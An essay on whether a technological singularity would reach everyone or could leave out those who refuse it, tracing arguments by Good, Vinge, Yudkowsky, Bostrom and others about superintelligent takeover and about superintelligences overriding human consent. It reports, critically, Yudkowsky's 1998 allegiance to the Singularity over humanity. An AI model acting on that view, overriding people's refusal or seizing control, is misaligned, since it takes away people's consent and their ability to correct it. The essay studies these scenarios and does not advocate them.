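# Whether a technological singularity must affect everyone, or could leave out those who refuse it

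## What it means to be affected, and what it means to opt out

The technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid transition, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, after which humans no longer determine the course of events. Its usual proposed cause is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers have disagreed since the 1990s about how much of humanity the transition would involve. Some hold that it would change or replace everybody. Others expect most people to carry on much as before while a minority advances in ways the rest cannot follow. They disagree partly because nobody yet has all the relevant facts, and partly because "taking part", "being affected" and "opting out" each cover several different things.

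### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build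 one before the 20th century ended.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and gave the event the name that stuck. Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said its essence was the creation of superhuman intelligence. John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress. Vinge also did not share Good's hope that such a machine would be docile. He thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

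Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

A person's ability to opt out of a singularity depends heavily on how it comes about. An interface or a biological treatment goes into particular people, so each of them has something to decline. A network that becomes intelligent includes its users, and a person could be part of it without choosing to be. An AI can be built without altering anyone's body or brain, so its builders have no reason to ask the public to accept an alteration, and a person can refuse every enhancement without affecting their project.

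Much of the early debate concerned one form of the AI route, the seed AI, which could start below human level and become superintelligent by redesigning itself. Another recurring idea is the upload, a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, describes three steps for making one: scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan and combining that with computational models of each type of neuron, and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human capacities, disagree about whether the original person survives this process.

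An upload is one kind of posthuman, a being descended or made from a human, with capacities far beyond any present human's. An unaugmented human has no technological enhancement, whether by choice or for lack of access. When Vinge wrote that the "Post-Human era" was coming, he meant that humankind would lose its central place, not that every human would disappear. His best case includes people who remain unaltered. He calls them "stay-behinds" and hopes they will be treated benignly.

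### The extropians, the singularitarians and the 1998 colloquium

The people who argued most about these questions in the 1990s did so by email. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to Bostrom, many people first met transhumanist ideas on the Extropians mailing list. Extropianism had a clear libertarian flavour at first, with "spontaneous order" among its principles, so individual consent was a natural place for people of that outlook to start.

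Singularitarians had a narrower aim. *Singularitarianism*, an entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the word to Mark Plus and its activist meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the spring 1999 launch notice for the movement's own mailing list, described people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document for the movement, defines the goal as the existence of at least one sufficiently powerful transhuman, which does not require anybody else to change. The early singularitarians also wanted the result to benefit humanity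 as a whole, so they were acting on behalf of several billion people who had not been consulted.

The most concentrated exchange took place in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson tried to hold a discussion to Vinge's concept of the singularity. He thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea properly. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, but Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who were also invited, did not. Each comment was limited to 1,500 words, according to Hanson (1998) in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments as a book chapter, *A critical discussion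 of Vinge's singularity concept*.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. During the list discussion, which survives in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he added that the shape of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted". The singularity might not happen, or it might arrive suddenly (a hard takeoff) or gradually (a soft one). Hanson conceded, with some exasperation, that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Vinge's two claims don't settle how many people the change would reach, so saying that it must reach everybody, or that it need not, is a further claim that needs its own argument.

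Of the thirteen commentators, Yudkowsky held that a singularity happens to everyone, while the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that most of humanity won't take part. In *Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) quoted Benford's comment in full and doubted its main claim, but found in it a useful distinction between the timescales on which individuals and larger groups pass through the change, each of which needs its own argument. A person might become an upload in an afternoon, while the human population might take a century to follow or might never follow at all.

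Benford conflated the prediction that most people won't take part with the prediction that the departure of a few "won't affect the bulk of humanity", who would barely notice. These are separate because people can feel the consequences of a change they take no part in. Vinge compares the singularity to the rise of humankind, which has affected rabbits a good deal even though they took no part in it.

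### Four things a person may want

Suppose a farmer keeps thirty cows outside a village of four hundred people. She sells milk in the nearest town and buys diesel, seed and medicine there. She hears that a transition to superintelligence is near, and she wants her life and her village to go on as they are. She could be asking for any of four things.

The narrowest way to opt out is to refuse changes to one's own body and mind. A village dairy farmer who opts out in this way takes no treatment, accepts no implant and does not become an upload. Transhumanists call the right she would invoke morphological freedom, which covers leaving one's body as it is as well as changing it. Other people can honour her refusal simply by leaving her alone, and she keeps her own memory, temper and lifespan. But the village may still change around her. Her son may decide to upload, her neighbours may come home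 from the clinic with minds she can no longer follow, and a machine in the town may produce milk at a hundredth of her price. Her refusal prevents none of this, and most of what she wanted to preserve consists of other people and what they do.

So she may want separation, which means living among people like herself in a community or territory with a boundary that keeps posthumans out. Vinge mentions a version from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans get the Earth and hard competition prevails everywhere else. Separation asks more of others than refusal does, since somebody must give up the land and maintain the boundary. The farmer needs only volunteers if she would be content to move to a settlement of like-minded people. But if she wants this village, with these four hundred people in it, she needs every one of them to refuse as well, and those who would have accepted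 must either leave or give way to her.

A boundary also stops people more easily than it stops the effects of what happens outside. As long as the village sells milk and buys diesel, a posthuman economy affects the prices it receives and pays. Even if the village stops trading, it shares the same atmosphere and sky with whatever lies outside.

Insulation means being free of the transition's effects, not only of its treatments. It comes closest to what the farmer said she wanted, and it is the hardest of the four to define. Strict insulation would keep out good effects along with bad ones, so if a superintelligence found the cure for a cattle disease, the farmer would still lose her herd. She more likely wants protection from harm and pressure, with some say over which benefits to let in. Somebody would then have to sort the effects for her and be able to block the ones she does not want.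 Distance alone cannot do that, and it is not strictly necessary either, since posthumans might in principle live at the end of her lane and take care not to disturb anything.

A singularity ends human control over the course of events, so in one sense it affects everybody alive at the time. The farmer might fairly answer that she never had that control, and that she cares about her work, her food, her neighbours, her safety, and whether her grandchildren can have the same. But the loss of human control may still matter to her. In his most hopeful picture, Vinge suggests giving the stay-behinds the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People in that position might be very comfortable, but they would not be insulated from the singularity, because their comfort would come from it and would last only as long as the godlike beings kept supplying it. A harder case is a farmer whose days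 pass exactly as before because a superintelligence has decided that they should. Her whole way of life now depends on a decision she cannot influence. Whether that is enough for her depends on whether she wanted only the life itself or also wanted it to be secure under human control.

The fourth thing is a veto, a refusal that stops the transition for everyone. If the farmer vetoes the transition, it never happens and so can't affect her. She has no treatment to refuse and nobody to live apart from. The village may still change, since tractors, milk prices and people leaving for the city were already changing it. But her veto overrides everyone who wanted the transition, including the neighbour who was counting on it to cure him. With her other options, she and the neighbour might both get what they want.

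Good and Vinge each supply an early objection to the veto. If Good was right that human survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine, the farmer would eventually die along with everybody else if her veto succeeded, though his claim won't persuade anyone who thinks the machine is the greater danger. Vinge doubted that a veto could succeed. He argued that all advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His example of such a law comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*, so the argument rests on a general view of competition rather than on any record of bans that failed. Still, it shows that the farmer would need obedience from every group on Earth capable of building a superintelligence, for as long as any such group exists.

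### Staying out and being shut out

Another farmer across the valley has the same number of cows, but she would take the enhancement tomorrow if she could pay for it, or if the people who have it were willing to share. A census would count both women as unaugmented. The difference is whether each could get the enhancement if she asked for it. A person who stays as she is has opted out if she would be given it, and has been shut out by others if she would be refused. Some people would be in both positions, because they would decline the enhancement if it were offered, but nobody has offered it to them.

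The early writers worried about exclusion at least as much as about refusal. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". In 1998 Vinge imagined something like a third world spread through the whole world, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains. In the same discussion Hal Finney, another regular on the list, predicted a "social shear" in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. His phrase "hanging back" could describe either farmer. Benford's forecast that the majority "won't take part" is similarly ambiguous. He expected those who went ahead to need protection from an outraged humanity, because "envy is eternal". People seldom envy what they have freely turned down, so that majority must include many who would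 have liked to take part. A forecast that most people will remain unaugmented, even if correct, is therefore no evidence that anyone can successfully refuse.

The two farmers also need different things from other people. Bostrom describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement options safely available to all persons. That would give the woman across the valley what she needs, but it wouldn't help the farmer who wants to stay as she is. It could even make her position worse if universal access led buyers, schools and neighbours to expect enhancement of everybody.

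## The argument that a singularity takes in everyone

In his 1998 comment for the colloquium, Yudkowsky lists three "facts" about the singularity. He settled for that word because English has none for an informed guess. The first is "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us." If he was right, neither farmer would have much to decide.

He used "everyone" to mean, first of all, every intelligent species. He argued that every such species passes through savagery, civilization and science into a singularity, unless it first destroys itself by nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) or some other disaster. Most members of most species never accept this but go through it anyway. Perhaps one species in a thousand can stay just short of the singularity for a long time. He thought humans were too competitive to be that species, and that deliberately trying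 to hold back would only raise the chance of a dead planet.

Yudkowsky had no other species to check this against, and the lack of any sign of alien civilizations raises a problem for part of it. Bostrom (1997) argues in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that a civilization slightly more advanced than ours could probably build self-replicating probes and spread in all directions at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light. He cites an estimate of ten billion habitable planets in our galaxy. If life arises easily, often leads to technology and often spreads, we should have noticed another civilization by now. Perhaps technological species are extremely rare, or they die out early. Yudkowsky's rule is compatible with either explanation, because neither concerns what happens to a species that reaches a singularity. But if many species reach one and then don't spread, a singularity can leave most of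 the cosmos unaffected, and it becomes less obvious that one on Earth must affect everyone here.

A species can go through something without all its members doing so. Humanity has been to the Moon, but only twelve people have walked on it. To conclude that a singularity would affect the farmer as well as the species, Yudkowsky needed to show that the change would be too fast to avoid, that it would reach physical matter, and that it would exempt nothing in ordinary life.

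### Speed, matter and ordinary life

In the colloquium comment, the singularity has a slow stage and a fast one. The slow stage begins with the first transhuman, who starts "complicating history", and it can last a generation. Then the transhumans write a seed AI, usually within a year, and its rise to superintelligence might take a fraction of a second. In the list discussion by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky gave a longer estimate, placing the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with transhuman scientific abilities.

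Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, a longer reply to the other commentators, described the mechanism as a feedback loop involving three quantities: the AI's intelligence, the computing power it runs on, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. Computing power is roughly fixed at first, but a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and so raises its intelligence again.

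Whether an AI can keep improving itself depends on how large a further gain each gain in intelligence makes possible. If each further gain is half as large as the last, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) stays below twice the first gain and the AI stalls, but if each is at least as large as the last, the AI keeps improving. Yudkowsky expected an AI to stall below human level until it understood its own architecture, then quickly pass humans without stopping. He conceded that Max More could be right that AIs would stall at about human level, but thought this would last ten years at most. Others doubted on economic grounds that progress would be so fast.

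The speed of a singularity matters because refusing takes time. Given a generation, a farmer who wanted no part in it could organise her neighbours, lobby a government or move to the hills, but she couldn't do any of these in an afternoon. Yet speed alone doesn't mean the change would affect her. A computer in a locked room could have a million thoughts in a minute without changing anything on her farm.

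The argument therefore needs the claim about matter. Yudkowsky held that ordinary matter wastes computing capacity. In his example, a basketball in flight uses septillions of potential computing elements to work out one simple curve. A superintelligence could replace the ball with a simulated one and have vast computing power left over, and he saw no reason it would ever change back. The same reasoning applies to anything made of atoms, and he wrote of the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements. On this reasoning, a pasture, thirty cows and four hundred villagers would all be raw material, even if the villagers had refused an implant.

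This premise matters most to the claim that a singularity would reach everyone, and Yudkowsky knew least about it. It requires a way to rearrange matter quickly and on an enormous scale. He told the list that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, when he assumed it would work. Bostrom was more careful in his colloquium comment. He thought that superintelligence would probably lead to nanotechnology fairly soon, but that without nanotechnology nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

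Benford had raised a different doubt. He thought that those who went ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power and supplies. Vinge disagreed, and found it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure. If so, the farmer couldn't protect her village by withholding milk or labour, because they would need neither. But their independence would also remove one reason for them to bother her.

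The claim that a singularity would exempt nothing in ordinary life rests on an argument by Yudkowsky, who traced human life back to three foundations: evolution, physics at the scale of everyday objects, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A farmer loves her son because evolution favoured parents who loved their children. Milk falls into her bucket because of gravity. She pays her debts partly because her neighbours would otherwise stop trading with her. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent design would supersede evolution, that a superintelligence would replace wasteful physics, and that superintelligences might have no conflicting goals or scarce resources for game theory to describe. Everything built on these foundations would then disappear with them. He wrote that human civilization would not survive the singularity, though people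 might.

In *Singularity Analysis* he raised the objection himself. People have already evolved, so ending evolution does not undo them. A simulated world could keep the old physics running, and an insulated society could keep its old ways of dealing with one another. He accepted that if the singularity for some reason preserved people exactly as they are, they "would not be part of the Singularity". This is a large concession, given his Fact One. The argument about foundations describes what happens to minds inside the singularity but gives no independent reason to think that everyone will be inside it.

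His fallback argument was that anyone who accepted even a slight increase in intelligence would begin to lose the fears that keep people attached to their present selves, and would sooner or later rebuild themselves completely. That may be true of people who accept a small enhancement and intend to refuse larger ones, but it doesn't apply to a farmer who accepts none.

### The end of the human era

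Vinge had made a similar-sounding claim five years earlier. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted that shortly after people have the means to create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". He described several ways humankind could lose its central place. One was physical extinction, which he did not think the most frightening. Posthumans might also still want minds of about human ability as components, to run devices or handle the lower functions of some larger being. Some of these minds might be very human-like but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. In the kindest outcome, some humans would be well-treated "stay-behinds". All of these futures would affect everyone, but in the last one some people would remain unaltered.

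Vinge was also wary of Yudkowsky's confidence. He wrote in 1998 that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and that this was a reason to evaluate its conclusions carefully. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had paired those claims, and that the pairing persuades people whether or not the claims are true, though he allowed that they sometimes are.

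Bostrom gave the most concrete version of the universal claim. In the colloquium, he complained that people treated the world after a singularity as unknowable, and offered a prediction. A superintelligence would start a wave of colonization that spread as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Matter within the sphere would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take whatever form best realized the values of the people who were most influential when somebody built the first superintelligence. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Re: After the Singularity*, Bostrom (1997) had suggested that these people's higher-order desires, their desires about what to desire, would determine everything that happened afterwards in a growing sphere centred on Earth.

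He called this the track hypothesis. It holds that the future contains several tracks, each leading to its own end state, and that once events are on a track they will follow it to the end. *Attractors and Values*, an earlier statement of the idea, gives the example of a world with only two possible end states, world dominion by religion A or by religion B. A village that follows neither religion has no track of its own, so it will either disappear or end up living under whichever religion wins.

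On this view the winners can reach everyone, but what happens to people depends entirely on what the winners value. If they value leaving people alone, their plans can include the farm. If they want as much pleasure as possible in the universe, a pasture with thirty cows is very unlikely to be the best use of its matter, even counting the farmer's contentment. The case that the farm would be lost therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the winners want the greatest possible amount of something. If they wanted only a great deal of it, they could stop early and leave plenty of room for farms.

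### Three questions and eight cases

Mitchell Porter, another of the commentators, proposed classifying such scenarios by listing the questions on which they differ and giving each combination of answers its own cell. Yudkowsky came close to doing this in *Singularity Analysis*. He thought there were only three real questions about what superintelligences would want. Would they need our atoms, or would they have all the resources they could use? Would they consider humans valuable? And if they did, would they raise us to posthuman capacities without our consent?

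Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers. Yudkowsky stated his outcomes as a handful of overlapping rules, which fill the cells as follows.

| Need our atoms? | Value humans? | Would force an upgrade? | Outcome | Does a person have a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | People become posthumans | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | People become posthumans or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient | Doubtful |
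| Yes | No | Yes | Everyone dies | No |
| Yes | No | No | Everyone dies | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | People become posthumans | No |
| No | Yes | No | People live on in a simulated world until they "grow up" | Yes, about upgrading |
| No | No | Yes | People get all the computing capacity they want, or keep their atoms and nobody bothers them | Yes |
| No | No | No | The same | Yes |

Yudkowsky asked about forced upgrades only for the case where superintelligences value humans, since otherwise they would have little reason to improve anyone. If they do not value humans, the answer to that question makes no difference, so the eight cells contain six distinct situations.

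The doubtful cell is one where two of his rules conflict. Under the first, efficiency determines whether people become posthuman or stay human for good, and he added that perhaps only the "valuable" part of a person would remain. Under the second, superintelligences that value humans and won't force them let them carry on until they are ready to change. Which rule applies presumably depends on how much the superintelligences need people's atoms.

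The simulated world comes from *Permutation City*, Greg Egan's novel about uploads. A person there can put off upgrading, but Yudkowsky did not say that anyone would have asked her before copying her into it. He also assumed that she would grow up eventually, so the choice he had in mind was mainly when to do so.

In the last two cells, superintelligences might hand out computing capacity to encourage other species to have their own singularities. Or they might ignore people altogether, for one of the many reasons he listed for the two not interacting. Being ignored would suit the farmer who wants to stay as she is, but it would shut out the woman across the valley who wants the enhancement.

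So a person clearly has some choice in three of the eight cells and clearly has none in four, but these counts are not odds. Yudkowsky said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that the arguments changed monthly, and that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. Porter later told the list that he had settled matters by flipping a coin. He said the result confirmed that a superintelligence would not uplift humans, but that whether it would leave them entirely alone "remains uncertain".

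The motives of superintelligences settle the outcome in every cell, and the farmer can choose only where they let her. Given beings with this much power over matter, there is a strong case that everyone will be exposed to the singularity. That doesn't mean everyone will be transformed, since in at least three cells she can remain an unaugmented human, if only for a time. Fact One is defensible if it means that everyone will be at the mercy of the result, but Yudkowsky's own cases contradict it if it means that everyone will become part of the singularity.

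The cells also rest on the assumption that all superintelligences would want the same things. Yudkowsky assumed this because he expected their goals to converge on the truth. If ten superintelligences had different goals, and one needed atoms and cared nothing for people, the village's survival would depend on whether the other nine were willing and able to stop it.

### Yudkowsky's change of view

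Yudkowsky opened his colloquium comment by warning that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he would side against humanity if the two conflicted. He reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, and that superintelligences would be better at working it out, more likely to be motivated by it and better able to bring it about. Creating them was therefore the best goal anyone could have in the meantime. If their existence turned out to be an evil, he argued, they would realise this and stop. If they exterminated somebody, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree. On this view the farmer's refusal does not count, because it only shows that she hasn't understood.

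All of this assumes that moral questions have true answers and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on them. Yudkowsky stated the assumption openly and admitted that if it was false he "could be suicidally wrong". Bostrom, in the same colloquium, thought part of it was false. He called it a mistake to expect that a being will drop its fundamental values for worthier ones once it becomes intelligent enough, since that is at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

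Yudkowsky answered in *Singularity Analysis* that goals a programmer had merely imposed would not last. An AI that keeps redesigning itself has to justify its goals again at each stage. If a goal with nothing to support it fades once, it will never come back, whereas a mind that reasons well will rediscover a goal grounded in truth. He gave an 85% chance that there is some level of intelligence beyond which true goals are certain to prevail. He rated the possibility that superintelligences might end up with essentially arbitrary goals "very slightly plausible".

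In the same paper, Yudkowsky began to retreat. He had once predicted that superintelligences would be ethical, but he now admitted that he had had no idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for spare atoms. At the time this weakened his confidence in the prediction but not his allegiance to the singularity. He had some idea where that allegiance came from. In a mock-biblical history of the debate that he posted to the list, each participant sees the singularity in terms of his own work. The science-fiction writers, used to underfunded space programmes, conclude that only a few will enter it. Yudkowsky exalts the singularity "above all other things" because he loves intelligence.

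Over the following years he dropped the allegiance and turned to designing a superintelligence that would protect people. That problem is urgent only if intelligence doesn't reliably lead to good goals on its own. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that he had been wrong to believe that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically do what is right. He had come to agree with Bostrom about values, but was much less sure than Bostrom had been that builders would get the values they intended.

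Yudkowsky still believed that a singularity would reach everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that if any group on the planet builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome. Bostrom's park-bench scenario required a serious mistake, whereas in the 2025 book failure happens unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

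The two claims also differ in form. According to the 1998 claim, the singularity would come to any species that survived long enough, and people could do little except hurry it or die first. The 2025 claim is conditional and doesn't cover a world in which nobody builds the machine, or in which people build one later with much better understanding. But once somebody does build it, the claim leaves even less room for exceptions than Fact One did. It belongs in the two cells of the table where everyone dies. There the farmer can't save herself by refusing treatment or living apart, and refusal would help her only if it stopped the builders.

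The review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the book's real focus is what would happen if engineers built a superintelligence. Critics have mostly disputed the step from building one to everyone dying. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue for their thesis. The reviewer expected a claim about current techniques to begin with an explanation of how modern AI systems work, but found a "completely abstract argument" instead. If the reviewer is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that a superintelligence would want anything fatal to humans. The outcomes in the table's other cells, where the farmer might live, would then be possible again, but she would still be exposed in all of them. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), which introduces a video on the book's argument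 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the claim as saying that the "current trajectory" to superintelligence will kill everyone. That wording also leaves open what a different trajectory would do.

The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compares the conflict they foresee to chess, in which modern programs beat the best human players so easily that the games are not even interesting. The analogy works well for how one-sided the conflict would be, but poorly for whether people could stay out of it, because a chess program has no power over somebody who declines to play. The claim that nobody could stay out depends on the same premise about matter that Yudkowsky needed in 1998. A superintelligence that wants the atoms in the farmer's field can take them whether or not she takes part in the conflict.

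## Whether superintelligent beings might leave people alone

A superintelligence that could take the atoms in the farmer's field might have no use for them. Nielsen allowed for this possibility in his comment for the 1998 colloquium. He defined a Dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area where people consider their own dominance important. A Limited AI could be just as intelligent, but it would dominate some niche that people do not seriously occupy, and parts of human life would go on much as before. Nielsen thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would be dominant, although people often assume so. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. High intelligence need not bring the wish or the ability to run other people's lives.

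His main comparison was with bacteria. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and superintelligent machines might likewise have little reason to compete with people for resources. Vinge liked the comparison and thought that people might even live in the same area as superhumans without ever recognising them as minds, perhaps taking them for another force of nature.

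The comparison with bacteria is less comforting for the farmer. Bacteria have persisted partly because nobody can get rid of them. Vinge describes how well they evolve around antibiotics, and the farmer has no such defence against a superintelligence. Where people can kill bacteria, they do so without a second thought, as she does each time she scalds a milk pail. Vinge also mentions the anaerobic bacteria, which lived on the open surface of the Earth until free oxygen poisoned their atmosphere almost two billion years ago. Other organisms had released that oxygen as waste, without attacking anybody. A superintelligent being in a different niche has less reason to want the farmer's field, but its waste heat could still ruin the field.

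### Sixteen zone barriers

Yudkowsky discussed the niche idea in *Singularity Analysis* and credited it to Bostrom, although Nielsen wrote the colloquium comment that makes the argument. It is one of sixteen "zone barriers" he listed, his term for any reason superintelligences would have little or no interaction with humanity, or would act to preserve the present world. The name comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which the highest forms of thought are possible only at the edge of the galaxy. Yudkowsky meant the list partly for novelists who need humans and superhumans in the same story, so it mixes serious proposals with plot devices. He rated each in words rather than numbers.

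| His rating | Zone barriers |
|---|---|
| Moderate probability | Superintelligences leave our universe; they conclude that no goal has any value and stop acting |
| Low probability | A compact commits them to supporting the species that made them; they keep people's earlier selves in an archive |
| Slightly plausible | Our world is a simulation that may not permit a singularity; superintelligences prefer other regions of space; progress stalls at a bottleneck |
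| Very slightly plausible | All of humanity upgrades in step; a group with advanced nanotechnology imposes a pause; people die but have immortal souls; rival superintelligences cancel out each other's efforts; superintelligences have arbitrary goals |
| Not plausible | Our world is already the ultimate good; physics confines higher thought to other parts of the galaxy; intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours; superintelligences refrain from interfering on principle |

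Arbitrary goals come near the bottom of the list because in 1998 Yudkowsky still expected intelligent minds to discover true goals. He later dropped that belief, and most of the current argument over whether a superintelligence would spare people is about arbitrary goals.

His 1998 belief also explains why he gave a moderate probability to superintelligences that stop acting. He imagined an AI that pursues its goals only provisionally while it tries to find out what is truly worth doing. If it became certain that nothing is worth doing, it would have no goals left and would do nothing. The farmer would be safe from such a machine, and from any successor that reached the same conclusion. But Bostrom's maker of park benches would keep making them, because it doesn't try to find out whether they are truly worth making.

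### Departure, and the people who remain

The zone barrier that Yudkowsky called leakage requires our universe to be a poor place for superintelligences to live but easy to leave. Each superintelligence would then go as soon as it could, and people's world would remain untouched except perhaps for a few artefacts. No known physics would let superintelligences leave the universe. Vinge put "leaking out" in the same general class as computing with infinite numbers, though such things no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

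Yudkowsky named Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) as his fictional model. Jo Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes this murder mystery as the book that introduced the idea of the singularity. Humanity vanishes in the 23rd century, except for people inside "bobbles", force fields in which no time passes, who later come out to an empty planet. By 50 million A.D., according to Kirkus Reviews, a few of them are trying to assemble the rest into a society that can last. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* compares their Earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has abandoned. Vinge leaves the cause of the disappearance open, and an alien attack is another possibility.

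The novel depicts the world after a departure better than it depicts opting out. Its survivors missed the singularity rather than refusing it, and the detective at the centre of the story had entered his bobble against his will. Everyone outside a bobble disappeared, so a farmer who had refused the singularity and stayed at home would presumably have disappeared too. The survivors also endanger one another. Those who entered their bobbles latest own more weapons than whole countries had in the 20th century, and a battle between their machines kills about half of the remaining people.

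The main difficulty with relying on superintelligences to leave is that the organisers of the settlement eventually want a singularity of their own. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, so the village stays safe only if every later one leaves too. Suppose 99 designs in 100 would leave and builders keep trying new ones at random. The chance that none has stayed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after a hundred attempts, and about 5% after three hundred.

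Real builders would try to fix a machine that vanished, because it would be of no use to them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about unambitious machines in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build a new one. A departing superintelligence could leave a guard behind to prevent a replacement from being built, but the farmer would then be living under the guard's power.

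Superintelligences might also stay in our universe but prefer to live elsewhere in it. Yudkowsky found this slightly plausible and took his example from *Heaven's Reach*, a novel by David Brin, who also took part in the colloquium. In the novel, species are increasingly drawn to strong gravity as they age, and end up near neutron stars and black holes. Yudkowsky thought that beings out there would very rarely want anything people have. Vinge suggested they might move because the surface of a neutron star might allow higher data rates. He worried, though, that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in our part of space. Those left behind would be a greater danger to people than those that moved away, even if far fewer stayed.

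Beings that prefer one place may also value others, just as someone who would rather live in the city may still collect rent from the country. Before Brin's species move to the neutron stars, they spend thousands of years or longer in gigantic structures built around suns, and such a structure could leave a planet in the dark.

### The compact and the archive

Under Yudkowsky's compact, which he gave a low probability, each superintelligence donates a quintillionth (10⁻¹⁸) of its available capacity to the species that created it. The reasoning comes from game theory. A species on the verge of a singularity would like to know how its creation will treat it, but perhaps only one in a quintillion can check what earlier superintelligences did for their makers before it goes ahead. If superintelligences want such species to go ahead, they have a reason to treat their own makers well, and the share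 they donate matches the odds that a species will check.

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If that were all the superintelligence had, a quintillionth would be 380 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station. Divided among eight billion people, that is about 0.05 watts each, which makes the compact useless, since a human body runs on about 100 watts. The compact would have to cover the output of roughly 2,100 Suns to keep everyone's body going, and about 450 million Suns to leave the Earth its present sunlight. It becomes generous if the superintelligence controls much of a galaxy. With ten billion Suns, each person's share would be nearly 500 million watts.

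Yudkowsky expected people to receive this support as computing capacity, inside a simulated world like the one in Egan's *Permutation City*. A simulated person might need far less power than a living one, but the farmer would have to be uploaded to receive the support. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nervous species might not want uploading, even into identical forms. He also expected the arrangement to be temporary, ending for each person when she became intelligent enough to join the singularity or, if human life turned out to be meaningless, to kill herself.

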